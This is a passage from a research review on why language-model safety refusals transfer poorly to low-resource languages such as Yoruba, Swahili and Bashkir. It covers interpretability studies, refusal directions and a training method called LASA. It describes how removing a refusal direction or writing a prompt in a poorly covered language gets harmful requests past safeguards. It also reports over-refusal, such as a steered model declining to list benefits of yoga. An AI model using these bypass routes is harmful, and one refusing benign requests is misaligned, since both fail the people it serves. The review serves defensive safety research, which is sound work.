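GPT-4o mini is the clearest evidence against the idea that models fail because they do not understand the request, since it seems to have understood most of the Yoruba prompts and refused almost none. Its comprehension score is an imperfect measure, however. It was only 50% in English, probably because some refusals were too short to show whether the model had understood the prompt. Qwen3 32B's low rate of harmful answers in Yoruba is not evidence of good safety training, because in Pidgin, where it understood 87% of the prompts, 28% of its responses were harmful.

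### Translating first and reasoning in English

If models fail because they misunderstand the request, translating it into English should restore refusals. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested this with the four commercial models. Translation cut the share of harmful requests for which the models fetched the page from 73.3% to 50.0% in Igbo and from 55.0% to 42.7% in Swahili. The rate for the original English requests was 39.1%, so translation closed about two-thirds of the gap in Igbo and three-quarters in Swahili. The share of Igbo requests that ended in a harmful answer also fell, from 55.3% to 29.5%, still well above the 17.7% in English.

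Translating the Chinese requests back into English didn't help. The models fetched the page for 44.0% of harmful requests before translation and 45.6% after. They already understood nearly all the requests in Chinese, so translation could do little to improve comprehension. The requests may also have come to sound less harmful as they were translated from English into Chinese and back. The same effect could explain part of the remaining gap in Igbo.

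Even the recovery in Igbo is only weak evidence about the cause, because a model that understood Igbo perfectly but had learned to refuse mainly in English would also recover. If the model translates the request itself and then refuses, it must have been able to extract the harmful meaning from the original, but if a separate system translates, the model may not have been able to understand the Igbo.

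Translation also has practical limits as a safeguard. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that safety-tuned models sometimes refuse to translate toxic text, and that specialised translation training helped detect such text mainly in high-resource languages. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English, but translating a question into English sometimes causes errors they would probably have avoided in the original language.

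Having a model reason in English doesn't reliably make it safer either. *Language Matters* (2025) found that forcing models to reason in English about prompts in other languages made their responses more toxic, except for Russian prompts. This is hard to explain as a simple comprehension problem, because reasoning in English should have made comprehension easier. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that the language of reasoning can affect a model's decisions about a nuclear launch even when the prompt stays in English.

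The language of the answer can matter too. In another experiment in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the researchers gave the commercial models an English request and a page in another language, then told them to answer either in English or in the page's language. Requiring Chinese or Hindi instead of English raised the rate of harmful answers by 12.3 percentage points. Misunderstanding the request can't explain the rise, because the request was the same English text in both conditions. In Igbo and Swahili, the average increase was only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance.

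### Where comprehension is the limit

Some models can barely read some languages. In tests by Anyanwu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B often repeated the Yoruba prompt word for word. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Apertus-70B, an open multilingual model, got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts, so its 9.0% rate of unsafe responses covers only the minority of prompts it could handle. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "robustness-by-failure" for apparent safety that comes from a failure to understand. The scoring rules in *AfriGuard* (2026) give a low safety rating to any response that avoids harm only because the model misunderstood.

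The amount of text a language has online doesn't fully predict how often models will give off-target or incoherent replies in it. Igbo and Chichewa are in the same lowest resource group in *TukaBench* (2026), but models gave such replies considerably more often in Igbo.

Models can misunderstand idioms even in a language they otherwise read well. In *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning*, Habib, Habib and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain 53 Bengali insults and their closest English equivalents. The models explained 89% of the Bengali insults correctly and 97% of the English ones. Step-by-step reasoning raised the Bengali figure to 95%, so some of the errors occurred because the models failed to use knowledge they already had.

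The models were much worse at judging how offensive the expressions were. On a five-point scale, their ratings were up to four points too high for mild slang and up to two points too low for threats. When the researchers asked the models to discuss a larger set of expressions as experts on Bengali culture, four of the five refused to discuss the most graphic sexual terms. All five correctly explained phrases such as "pack of subhumans". Explaining an insult is reasonable, so answering was not in itself a failure. But the refusals seem to have depended on sexual vocabulary, so a model could miss a threat or a call to hatred in ordinary words even if it understood every word.

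## Do different languages meet in one concept space inside a model?

A model may understand a Swahili request well but still represent it with different activations from the English version. The more the activations differ, the less likely refusals learned in English are to carry over to Swahili.

In a common account, a model processes language in three stages. The early layers combine tokens into words and phrases. The middle layers process meaning in a form that is largely the same for every language. The late layers turn the result into words in the output language. Researchers often call the middle stage a shared concept space.

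### Reading out the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) set out this account for Meta's Llama-2 models, whose training text was about 90% English. They used the logit lens. A model normally converts only its final activation into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activation, giving the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

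In one test, researchers gave models four French words with their Chinese translations, then asked for the Chinese for "fleur" (flower). In the first half of the layers, the logit lens produced nothing meaningful. The English word "flower", which appeared nowhere in the prompt, then became the most likely output, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the largest model, which has 80 layers, English led from about layer 41 to layer 70. The researchers found similar patterns for German, French and Russian.

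Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's middle layers represent concepts rather than translate everything into English. They think these concepts lie closer to English words because English dominated the training. They found that most of a middle-layer activation lies in directions that barely affect the next word, so the logit lens misses it. The lens can also only produce tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it would show even an activation that belonged to no language as the nearest word.

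Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, avoided this problem by comparing activations with each other. At each layer, they measured how similar the activations for 5,260 English sentences were to those for their Chinese translations. They then subtracted the average similarity between unrelated sentences, because even those tend to have similar activations within a layer. The difference was largest in the middle layers. The researchers call this shared region a semantic hub, after a theory that one area of the human brain combines meaning from different senses.

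### Swapping activations between languages

Similar activations could be a side effect of training that has no influence on the model's output. Researchers test this with activation patching, in which they copy an activation from one prompt into another and see how the output changes.

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, gave Llama-2-7B a source prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and a target prompt to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time. When they copied it before layer 12, the model still produced the Chinese for "lemon". From layer 12 to about layer 16, it produced the Italian for "lemon", and after that the Italian for "book". The model therefore determined the output language in earlier layers than the concept, and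 the language could change while the concept stayed the same.

This still leaves two possibilities. The model might have one representation of "book" for all languages, or a separate one for each language along with a way to translate between them. If there is a single representation, the activation for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ might be roughly the sum of a concept part and a language part:

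$$h(C,\ell) = z_C + z_\ell$$

Averaging over $k$ languages would then leave the concept part intact and blend only the language parts:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(C,\ell_i) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}$$

Dumas and colleagues averaged activations for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and inserted the average where the model had read the French word for "lemon". The model produced the Chinese word for "book", and with a higher probability than when the activation came from a single language pair. If each language had its own version of the concept, the model should not have been able to use the average. Averaging also helped in five other models. The researchers suggest that averaging works like a majority vote, since the model may represent a word poorly in one language but well in others.

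These experiments used simple nouns, mostly for things that are easy to picture. Whether a request is harmful usually depends on the whole sentence, so a shared representation of "lemon" is only indirect evidence of a shared representation of harm.

### Tracing features

Feature tracing breaks a model's activations into features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of content, and estimates how the features influence one another. Researchers at Anthropic used it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were among the most influential in all three.

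The researchers then suppressed the features for opposites and activated synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym in whichever language the prompt used. However, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength, so the features they identified may be only part of the mechanism.

They also measured how many features were active for both a paragraph and its translation. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, and it was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts.

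### A neutral space or an English one?

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that the shared space is centred on English rather than treating all languages alike. For text in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, the logit lens showed words that carry meaning in English before they appeared in the output language. Steering also worked better with directions computed from English than from the language of the text. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku's multilingual features often had stronger direct links to English output words than to words in other languages.

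But the central language seems to depend on the training text. Wu and colleagues found that when Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, processed English, its middle layers were closer to Chinese words. BLOOM, whose training was more balanced, had no clear central language, yet translations were most alike in its middle layers. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tests this more directly, using models its researchers trained on different mixtures of English and other languages. It reports that shared representations formed even without English or any other dominant language.

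Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, add evidence from EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. They repeated the averaging experiment, leaving English out of the averages, and compared these averages with activations from a prompt that copied English words. When the output language was Chinese or Russian, the averages worked at least as well as the English activations. If every concept had to pass through English, the English activations should have worked better.

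The evidence therefore fits a shared concept space that leans towards the dominant training language better than hidden translation into English. This lean isn't necessarily bad for safety if Swahili requests still produce activations close to those of their English versions.

### The input language leaves a trace in every layer

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, challenge the idea that the middle layers discard information about the input language. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament through Llama 3.2 1B in Portuguese, Spanish and French. Even in a middle layer, at least 98% of the sentences had activations closest to the average for their own language. A simple classifier could also identify about 200 languages from the activations. Its F-score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.91 in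 the first layer and about 0.88 in the middle layers.

As Martins and Dunn acknowledge, this doesn't rule out shared concepts. In the formula above, the language part can be present in every layer while the concept part stays the same across languages. Their method may also favour language, because they averaged the activations of every token in a sentence, whereas Wu and colleagues used only the last one. If larger models share more between languages, as the Anthropic comparison suggests, one would expect a model with a billion parameters to share the least.

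Still, the result suggests one way safety training could fail to carry over to other languages. If a model learns to refuse mostly from English examples, its refusals may depend on the request being in English as well as on its content.

### How few low-resource languages researchers have tested

Most of the evidence for a shared space comes from languages with plenty of text online.

| Study | Main method | Languages besides English | Low-resource languages |
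|---|---|---|---|
| Wendler and colleagues | Logit lens | Chinese, French, German, Russian | None |
| Dumas and colleagues | Swapping activations | Nine in the main tests, including Chinese, Finnish and Korean | None |
| Wu and colleagues | Comparing translations, logit lens, steering | Chinese, Spanish | None |
| Schut and colleagues | Logit lens, steering | Dutch, French, German, Mandarin | None |
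| Körner and colleagues | Swapping activations | Ten, including Estonian and Finnish | Swahili and Welsh, both absent from the model's training data |

German and Chinese each made up less than 0.2% of Llama-2's training text, but the total was so large that each still had billions of tokens, far more than is available in most low-resource languages.

Körner and colleagues examined EuroLLM at 26 points during its training and found that a shared space formed early. How well a language connected to it depended on that language's share of the training text. Inserting averaged concept representations improved translation into English the most, followed by Chinese and then Russian, the same order as their shares. The model largely failed to translate to or from Swahili and Welsh, which were missing from the training data. Cantonese was also missing, but the model handled it fairly well, probably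 because it resembles Mandarin.

The experiment included prompts to translate from Swahili, and the model often produced the right English word when the researchers inserted an averaged concept. This is weak evidence about how the model represents Swahili, because the researchers had overwritten the activation of the Swahili word.

Rare words were a weak point even in well-covered languages. When the researchers inserted averaged concepts, the model almost never produced the correct word for some of the rarest ones. This could matter for safety because harmful requests often depend on one unusual word, such as "hot-wire" in the earlier car theft request.

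Translation into and out of the less well-covered languages improved in the last tenth of training, when EuroLLM's developers added texts translated directly between many languages, not just to and from English. Körner and colleagues see adding such texts as a promising way to connect these languages to the shared space. But the developers also greatly increased the share of high-quality text then, so the added translations may not be the only cause.

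Evidence from reasoning tasks also suggests that low-resource languages are less well connected to the shared concept space. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models' internal states in Swahili and Telugu were less similar to those in English than were the states in high-resource languages. In Thai, the states were closer to English when the model answered correctly, but in Swahili the similarity was weak even then. A model can apparently solve a problem in Swahili without processing it in much the same way as in English. If this is also true of harmful requests, a competent answer in Swahili doesn't show that the request reached the part of the space where the model learned to refuse.

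### Anchoring safety training in the middle layers

In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to use the shared space to make models safer. Their method, Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment, starts by finding the "semantic bottleneck", the layer where activations depend most on meaning and least on language.

To find it, they run the same requests through the model in several languages and group the activations in two ways, by request and by language. At each layer, they measure how well each grouping fits using the silhouette score. For a single activation, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

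$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The score approaches 1 when an activation is much closer to its own group than to any other, and is negative when it is closer to another group. Suppose the activation for a Swahili request about bombs has an average distance of 2 from its translations and 5 from the versions of the nearest other request. Its score by request is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. If its average distance is 5 from the other Swahili requests and 4 from the requests in the nearest other language, its score by language is (4 − 5)/5 = −0.2. The researchers averaged these scores over all activations in each layer and chose the layer where the score by request exceeded the score by language by the most. This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. In all seven models they examined, the chosen layer was between 43% and 68% of the way through the network.

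Next, they train a small network, the safety semantic interpreter, to classify activations from that layer as harmful or harmless. The rest of the model stays fixed during this step, and all the examples are in English, Chinese or Korean. Finally, they train the model to respond according to the interpreter's classification. When the interpreter flags a request, the system adds a note that begins "Harmful query detected. I should refuse this request" before the model responds. Otherwise, the model responds as usual.

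Yang and colleagues tested this on MultiJail and on a translated version of HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Averaged over both test sets and ten languages, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe response) fell from 24.7% to 2.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 18.8% to 4.1% in Qwen2.5-7B. They also applied six standard training methods to the same three languages. The table gives the results for Swahili and Bengali, which none of the training covered, along with the lowest rate any standard method achieved.

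| Model and test set | Swahili: original | Swahili: best standard method | Swahili: LASA | Bengali: original | Bengali: best standard method | Bengali: LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 46% | 19% | 8% | 39% | 9% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench | 58% | 23% | 16% | 65% | 15% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail | 56% | 44% | 13% | 27% | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 86% | 56% | 25% | 52% | 14% | 16% |

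LASA's clearest improvement is for Qwen in Swahili. On MultiJail, standard training left the rate between 44% and 57%, depending on the method, while LASA reduced it to 13.0%. On HarmBench, a quarter of the Swahili attacks still succeeded with LASA. In Bengali, LASA had only a small advantage on MultiJail and was slightly worse than the best standard method on HarmBench. Standard safety training can therefore carry over well to a language it didn't include, and Swahili seems to be an unusually hard case for Qwen.

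The Swahili figures are also less certain than the others. GPT-4o judged the responses, and its judgments matched human ones for 96.5% of responses overall but only 80% in Swahili. That check covered 200 responses across ten languages, or about 20 per language. But even an error rate of one in five would be unlikely to explain a drop from around 50% to 13%.

A more serious gap is that Yang and colleagues do not report how often the models refused harmless requests. Scores on general knowledge, maths and conversation tests stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the models clearly weren't refusing everything. But those tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so they might not reveal whether the models had become too quick to refuse requests in Swahili.

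LASA also depends on the harm being fairly explicit. The researchers rewrote some harmful requests with emoji. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time when the emoji closely matched the original words and 11% of the time when the model had to infer the meaning.

### What the repair implies about the cause

The interpreter was trained on English, Chinese and Korean, yet it also seems to have worked for most Swahili requests. So the middle layers of Qwen and Llama must hold useful information about what those requests mean, in a form similar to the one they use for high-resource languages. Failure to understand harmful Swahili requests is therefore probably not the main reason these two models answer them.

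How well a model understands a language still seems to limit how accurately the interpreter can classify requests in it. Across the Qwen2.5 models, the interpreter classified Swahili requests more accurately in models that scored higher on Swahili exam questions, though the gains were smaller among the highest-scoring models. A curve fitted to these results explained 98.8% of the variation, but the curve has three adjustable values and the researchers list only six Qwen2.5 models, so the close fit means less than it would with more models.

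The repair can't distinguish between the other three explanations, because it would probably help under all of them. If a model represents the content of a Swahili request but doesn't link it to harm, the interpreter supplies the link. If the model's own harm signal is too weak, the interpreter can amplify it, since it learns its own boundary between harmful and harmless. If the signal is strong but doesn't lead to refusal, the written note gives the model another route to refusal. More direct tests would check whether the model's own refusal direction works in Swahili, or whether recalibrating its threshold with a few examples is enough.

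When Yang and colleagues attached the interpreter to the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the average attack success rate was 8.0%, worse than the best standard method's 4.4%. Activations in the final layers group mainly by language, so a classifier trained on three languages has more trouble with a fourth. Comparing layers this way therefore shows where harm is easiest to detect across languages, which may not be where the model's own refusals break down. In Sarvam-30B, for example, Kompella and Mahajan placed the failure in the late layers.

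Feature tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how a model could share a concept across languages and still fail to refuse in some of them. Features for specific dangers, such as hacking, seem to form during pretraining. Later training seems to connect them to more general features for harmful requests, which trigger refusal. If that later training is mostly in English, a Swahili request could activate the features for a specific danger without activating the general ones strongly enough to produce a refusal.

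## Does a model's representation of harm carry over to other languages?

A model can represent a concept such as "lemon" the same way in every language without using the same mechanism to refuse requests in each. To test whether languages share that mechanism, researchers find the direction in the model's activations that governs refusal in one language, then steer the model along it in another. The results depend heavily on which languages they choose.

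### The refusal direction in English

In 2024, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reported that one direction largely controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers found each direction from English instructions, using the difference in averages described earlier.

The researchers then used steering to test whether the direction causes refusal. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful instructions, so refusal depended on it. Adding it was enough to make the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

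Adding the direction can make a model refuse almost anything, as the yoga refusal shows, so the second test is weak evidence that a model recognises harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later compared 11 kinds of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals because the model lacks an ability, and found that they had distinct directions rather than a single one. But steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

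### Fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the English refusal direction works in other languages. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages, including German, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba, with Google Translate. Aziz and colleagues later extended the resulting dataset, PolyRefuse, to Swahili and eight other languages.

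Removing the refusal direction taken from English made models comply with far more harmful requests in languages they had handled safely, whatever the script. Removing the direction taken from German, Chinese or Thai also raised compliance in the other languages, to nearly 90% or higher in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. English therefore doesn't seem to have a special role in refusal. Adding the English direction cut Gemma's compliance to 0% in most languages.

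Yoruba was the main exception. Even without steering, the three models complied with 56.6% to 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% to 9.6% in English. Adding the English direction only halved Gemma's compliance rate in Yoruba, to 28%. A direction taken from Yoruba had little effect in most other languages. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim of universality to "safety-aligned" languages, where a model already refuses reliably.

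These compliance rates come from WildGuard, an automated judge that classified the responses after translation into English. In Yoruba, the choice of judge can greatly affect the measured refusal rate. WildGuard's verdicts imply that Gemma refused 43.4% of the harmful requests, whereas Aziz and colleagues, using GPT-4o mini as the judge, reported 66.6% on the same test set.

### Parallel directions, poor separation

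Wang and colleagues found that the refusal directions of different languages were roughly parallel. They think models still fail in some languages because harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart in those languages. The activations of harmful requests that models answered tended to lie between those of harmless requests and those of refused harmful ones. When the researchers shifted these activations towards those of the refused requests, models refused at least 75% of the previously answered requests in each of six languages, which did not include Yoruba.

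The researchers' choice of examples may have made the directions look more alike than they are. Before computing each language's direction, they discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. This removed the requests most likely to reveal a difference between languages.

The researchers measured separation with the silhouette score, which Yang and colleagues used to find their semantic bottleneck. Here the two groups are harmful and harmless requests in a single language, so a score near 0 means they overlap.

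| Language | Llama: separation | Llama: compliance | Qwen: separation | Qwen: compliance | Gemma: separation | Gemma: compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% | 0.389 | 9.6% | 0.306 | 0.4% |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5% | 0.241 | 13.5% | 0.288 | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% | 0.196 | 14.9% | 0.283 | 3.1% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% | 0.214 | 21.0% | 0.276 | 4.5% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% | 0.288 | 74.0% | 0.230 | 56.6% |

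In Gemma, compliance rises steadily as separation falls. But in Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has better separation than German and far higher compliance. Poor separation, at least as the silhouette score measures it, can't explain why these two models fail in Yoruba.

One reason may be that the silhouette score is a ratio of distances. If every distance between activations halved, the score would stay the same, but harmful requests might no longer lie far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. The score also counts differences in every direction, while refusal seems to depend mainly on one. And because the score covers one language at a time, it can't show whether harmful Yoruba requests lie near harmful English ones.

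### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse, so Ivanova added three more and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B.

| Language | Compliance with harmful requests | Separation | Compliance after adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
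| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

This time, separation matches compliance well, apart from a small reversal between Bashkir and Tajik. Yoruba's silhouette score is much lower than in the smaller Qwen model, which suggests that these scores can be compared only within one model.

Adding the English direction almost eliminated compliance in Belarusian but only about halved it in Bashkir and Tajik. The later steps that produce a refusal therefore still respond to the English direction in Bashkir and Tajik, but less reliably than in Belarusian.

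Models may do better in Belarusian because it is closely related to Russian, which has far more text online. Tajik is also close to Persian, but it uses Cyrillic rather than Arabic script. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B refused 67.0% of harmful requests in Persian, while the larger Qwen model refused 8% in Tajik. A closely related language with more text online may help little if it uses a different script, although this comparison involves two models and two judges.

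### Correcting for the ceiling

Removing a direction can't raise compliance much in a language where it is already high. In Tajik, removing the English direction raised it from 92.0% to 99.1%. That is only seven percentage points, but no more than eight were possible. Ivanova corrects for this ceiling by dividing the increase by the largest possible increase:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

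For Tajik, this gives (0.991 − 0.920)/(1 − 0.920), or about 0.89. For Bashkir, where compliance rose from 87.9% to 97.7%, it gives 0.81. So most of Qwen's refusals in these languages, though rare, depended on the English direction.

Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik worked less well, and Ivanova concludes that neither reliably affects refusal in any language tested. Removing the Bashkir direction barely changed compliance in English. In Bashkir, it lowered compliance to 72.2% (a corrected effect of −1.30), whereas removing a true refusal direction should have raised it.

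That conclusion seems too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, a corrected effect of 0.63. Ivanova counts the Belarusian direction's smaller effect on Tajik, 0.56, as successful transfer. The corrected scores are also unstable when the model already complies with most harmful requests. Qwen originally refused only about 46 of the 572 harmful requests in Tajik, so changing one response moves the Tajik score by about 0.02.

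The poor refusal directions from these languages are also unsurprising. If a model rarely refuses in Bashkir, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts will contain little related to refusal and may mostly reflect topic or wording.

Comparing directions at only one layer can also miss a signal that is present at another. Ivanova compared them at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost at a right angle to the English one. The Bashkir direction lined up better with English at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction did so at around layers 20 to 25.

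The quality of the translations is also uncertain. Ivanova is not a native speaker of any of the three target languages and checked the machine translations using a knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi. The check was weakest for Bashkir, which also had the poorest separation.

### How much of the English difference remains?

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, argue that refusal barely transfers to the African languages Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They built the LoDNA dataset from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of English questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then reworded them to sound more natural in their communities.

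The researchers calculated the difference between the harmful and harmless averages in English, $r_{en}$, and in each other language, $r_\ell$. The retained component is the percentage of the English difference that the other language reproduces:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}} \times 100$$

This equals the cosine between the two differences multiplied by their relative length, so it can be low because the other language's difference is short or because it points in another direction. Suppose the English difference is (3, 4). If a model's difference in the other language is (0.6, 0.8), it points in the same direction but is only a fifth as long, so the model retains 20% of the English signal in a weaker form. If another model's difference is (7, −4), it also retains 20%, but its signal is largely different, because the difference is longer than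 the English one and has a cosine of only 0.12 with it.

The table gives the retained component at layer 16, first for the literal translations and then for the localised versions.

| Language | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
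| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. Most of the loss came from the direction of the differences rather than their length. They were between 28% and 60% as long as the English one (each literal figure divided by its cosine), so they would have retained that much if they had pointed in the same direction.

Localising the prompts lowered the retained component in 10 of the 12 cases, but never by more than about three percentage points, so unfamiliar cultural references don't seem to be the main reason for the low figures. But some prompts were barely rewritten. One Swahili pair about opening a fake bank account differs only in the word for "fake".

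The cosine between the literal and localised differences was at least 0.95, which Oppong and colleagues take as evidence that the two versions have similar meanings. But they subtracted the same harmless average from both, so the differences would also look alike if that average was far from every harmful prompt for an unrelated reason, such as its subject matter.

### Does low retention prove a failed mapping?

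Oppong and colleagues interpret their results as a failure to map harm in these languages onto the representation that triggers refusal in English. This interpretation fits the fact that Llama, which had a much higher retained component in Swahili than in Amharic, also refused harmful requests far more often in Swahili in tests by Aziz and colleagues.

But the figures are hard to interpret because the source of the harmless prompts varied by language. The English ones came from a dataset about prompt safety, the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences, and the Hausa and Swahili ones from a general set of instructions. The English difference may therefore separate harmful from harmless requests, while the Twi difference may separate harmful questions from ordinary sentences. The two could point in different directions even if the model represented harm identically in both languages.

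Aziz and colleagues' results suggest that this is a serious problem. Swahili's retained component in Qwen was negative, meaning that harmful Swahili prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. But one layer earlier in the same model, Aziz and colleagues found that harmful Swahili requests usually scored higher than harmless ones. Their direction came from ten languages rather than English alone, but they also used translations of the same harmless requests in every language.

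Kompella and Mahajan ran a more tightly controlled comparison in Sarvam-30B by pairing each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one and translating both. In a middle layer, the English harm direction had a cosine of about 0.90 with those of five Indian languages. The harmful and harmless averages were closer together in those languages than in English, so the retained component would be roughly 53% to 60%. Matched prompts may not be the only reason for the higher figure, because Sarvam-30B's developers built it specifically for Indian languages.

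Even if the English signal really is lost in another language, the model may have failed to understand the request, rather than understood it and failed to connect it to harm. Oppong and colleagues say that Mistral clearly understood a Swahili request for help finding a buyer for stolen goods, but a reviewer wrote of the same example that it did not understand the literal version and only partly understood the localised one. The outputs in Twi and Amharic were often repetitive or garbled.

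The researchers also estimated the chance that a model would give a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its Swahili equivalent. This chance averaged about 1% for both versions of the prompts. They give no comparable figure for English, so it is unclear how much of the low rate is due to language. They did not steer the models, so their results show that weak retention and weak refusal are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

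### Harmless requests that look harmful

The choice of harmless prompts can also make transfer look better than it is. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a simple classifier on English activations and tested it in nine other languages. They used ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts in one test and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, taken from the XSTest dataset, in the other. XSTest also contains harmful requests written as a contrast, which Balani and Panda mistakenly describe as safe at one point but label as harmful in the experiment.

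| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: ordinary harmless prompts | Qwen2.5-7B: look-alikes | Aya-Expanse-8B: look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The figures are AUCs. The classifier separated harmful prompts from ordinary harmless ones almost perfectly in every language. When the harmless prompts were look-alikes, it remained reliable in French and fairly reliable in Hindi, but did little better than guessing in Amharic. Information about harm can therefore carry over well enough to separate a request for bomb instructions from a request for a recipe, but not well enough for subtler distinctions.

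Poor translation is another possible explanation, so Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese scored about the same, but switching to look-alikes lowered the AUC in Qwen by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese.

This check could miss an important kind of translation error. If a translator rendered "kill a computer process" using the Telugu verb for killing a person, translating the phrase back might still produce the original English. The Telugu request would sound more violent than the original, which could explain why the classifier got it wrong.

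Another possibility is that a model loses information when its tokenizer breaks words into many pieces. Qwen's tokenizer used about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, but about one in Mandarin. Fragmentation can't be the full explanation, because the tokenizer used just over five in both Hindi and Amharic, yet the AUC fell far more in Amharic. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of fragmentation from that of scarce training text.

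The AUC also doesn't show which group's scores changed. Harmful Amharic requests may have scored too low, or harmless requests that resemble them too high. Only the first error would help explain why a model answers harmful requests, since the second would more naturally lead it to refuse harmless ones.

### Universal or graded?

The evidence for universality is strongest for the later part of the process, refusal. In every language that Wang and colleagues or Ivanova tested, removing the English refusal direction made refusals rarer, and adding it generally made them more common. However, the claim is partly circular because it is limited to safety-aligned languages, which are by definition those in which models already refuse. The finding shows that working refusals rely on a common direction, but it can't be used to predict whether a model will refuse in a language such as Tajik.

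How clearly a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones seems to vary gradually across languages. Belarusian falls between English and Bashkir, and Hindi between French and Amharic. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found a similar decline across 18 languages in three models, with almost no separation in some of the lowest-resource languages. The decline doesn't follow resource level exactly, though. Yoruba, for example, has high silhouette scores in two models.

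Transfer as a whole is therefore better described as "graded", even if the refusal direction is widely shared. The tests in European languages described earlier showed that a shared direction doesn't guarantee that refusals learned in one language will carry over to another. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* also found that training in several languages could improve safety without lowering scores on Global-MMLU.

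## Is harm recognised but too weakly to trigger refusal?

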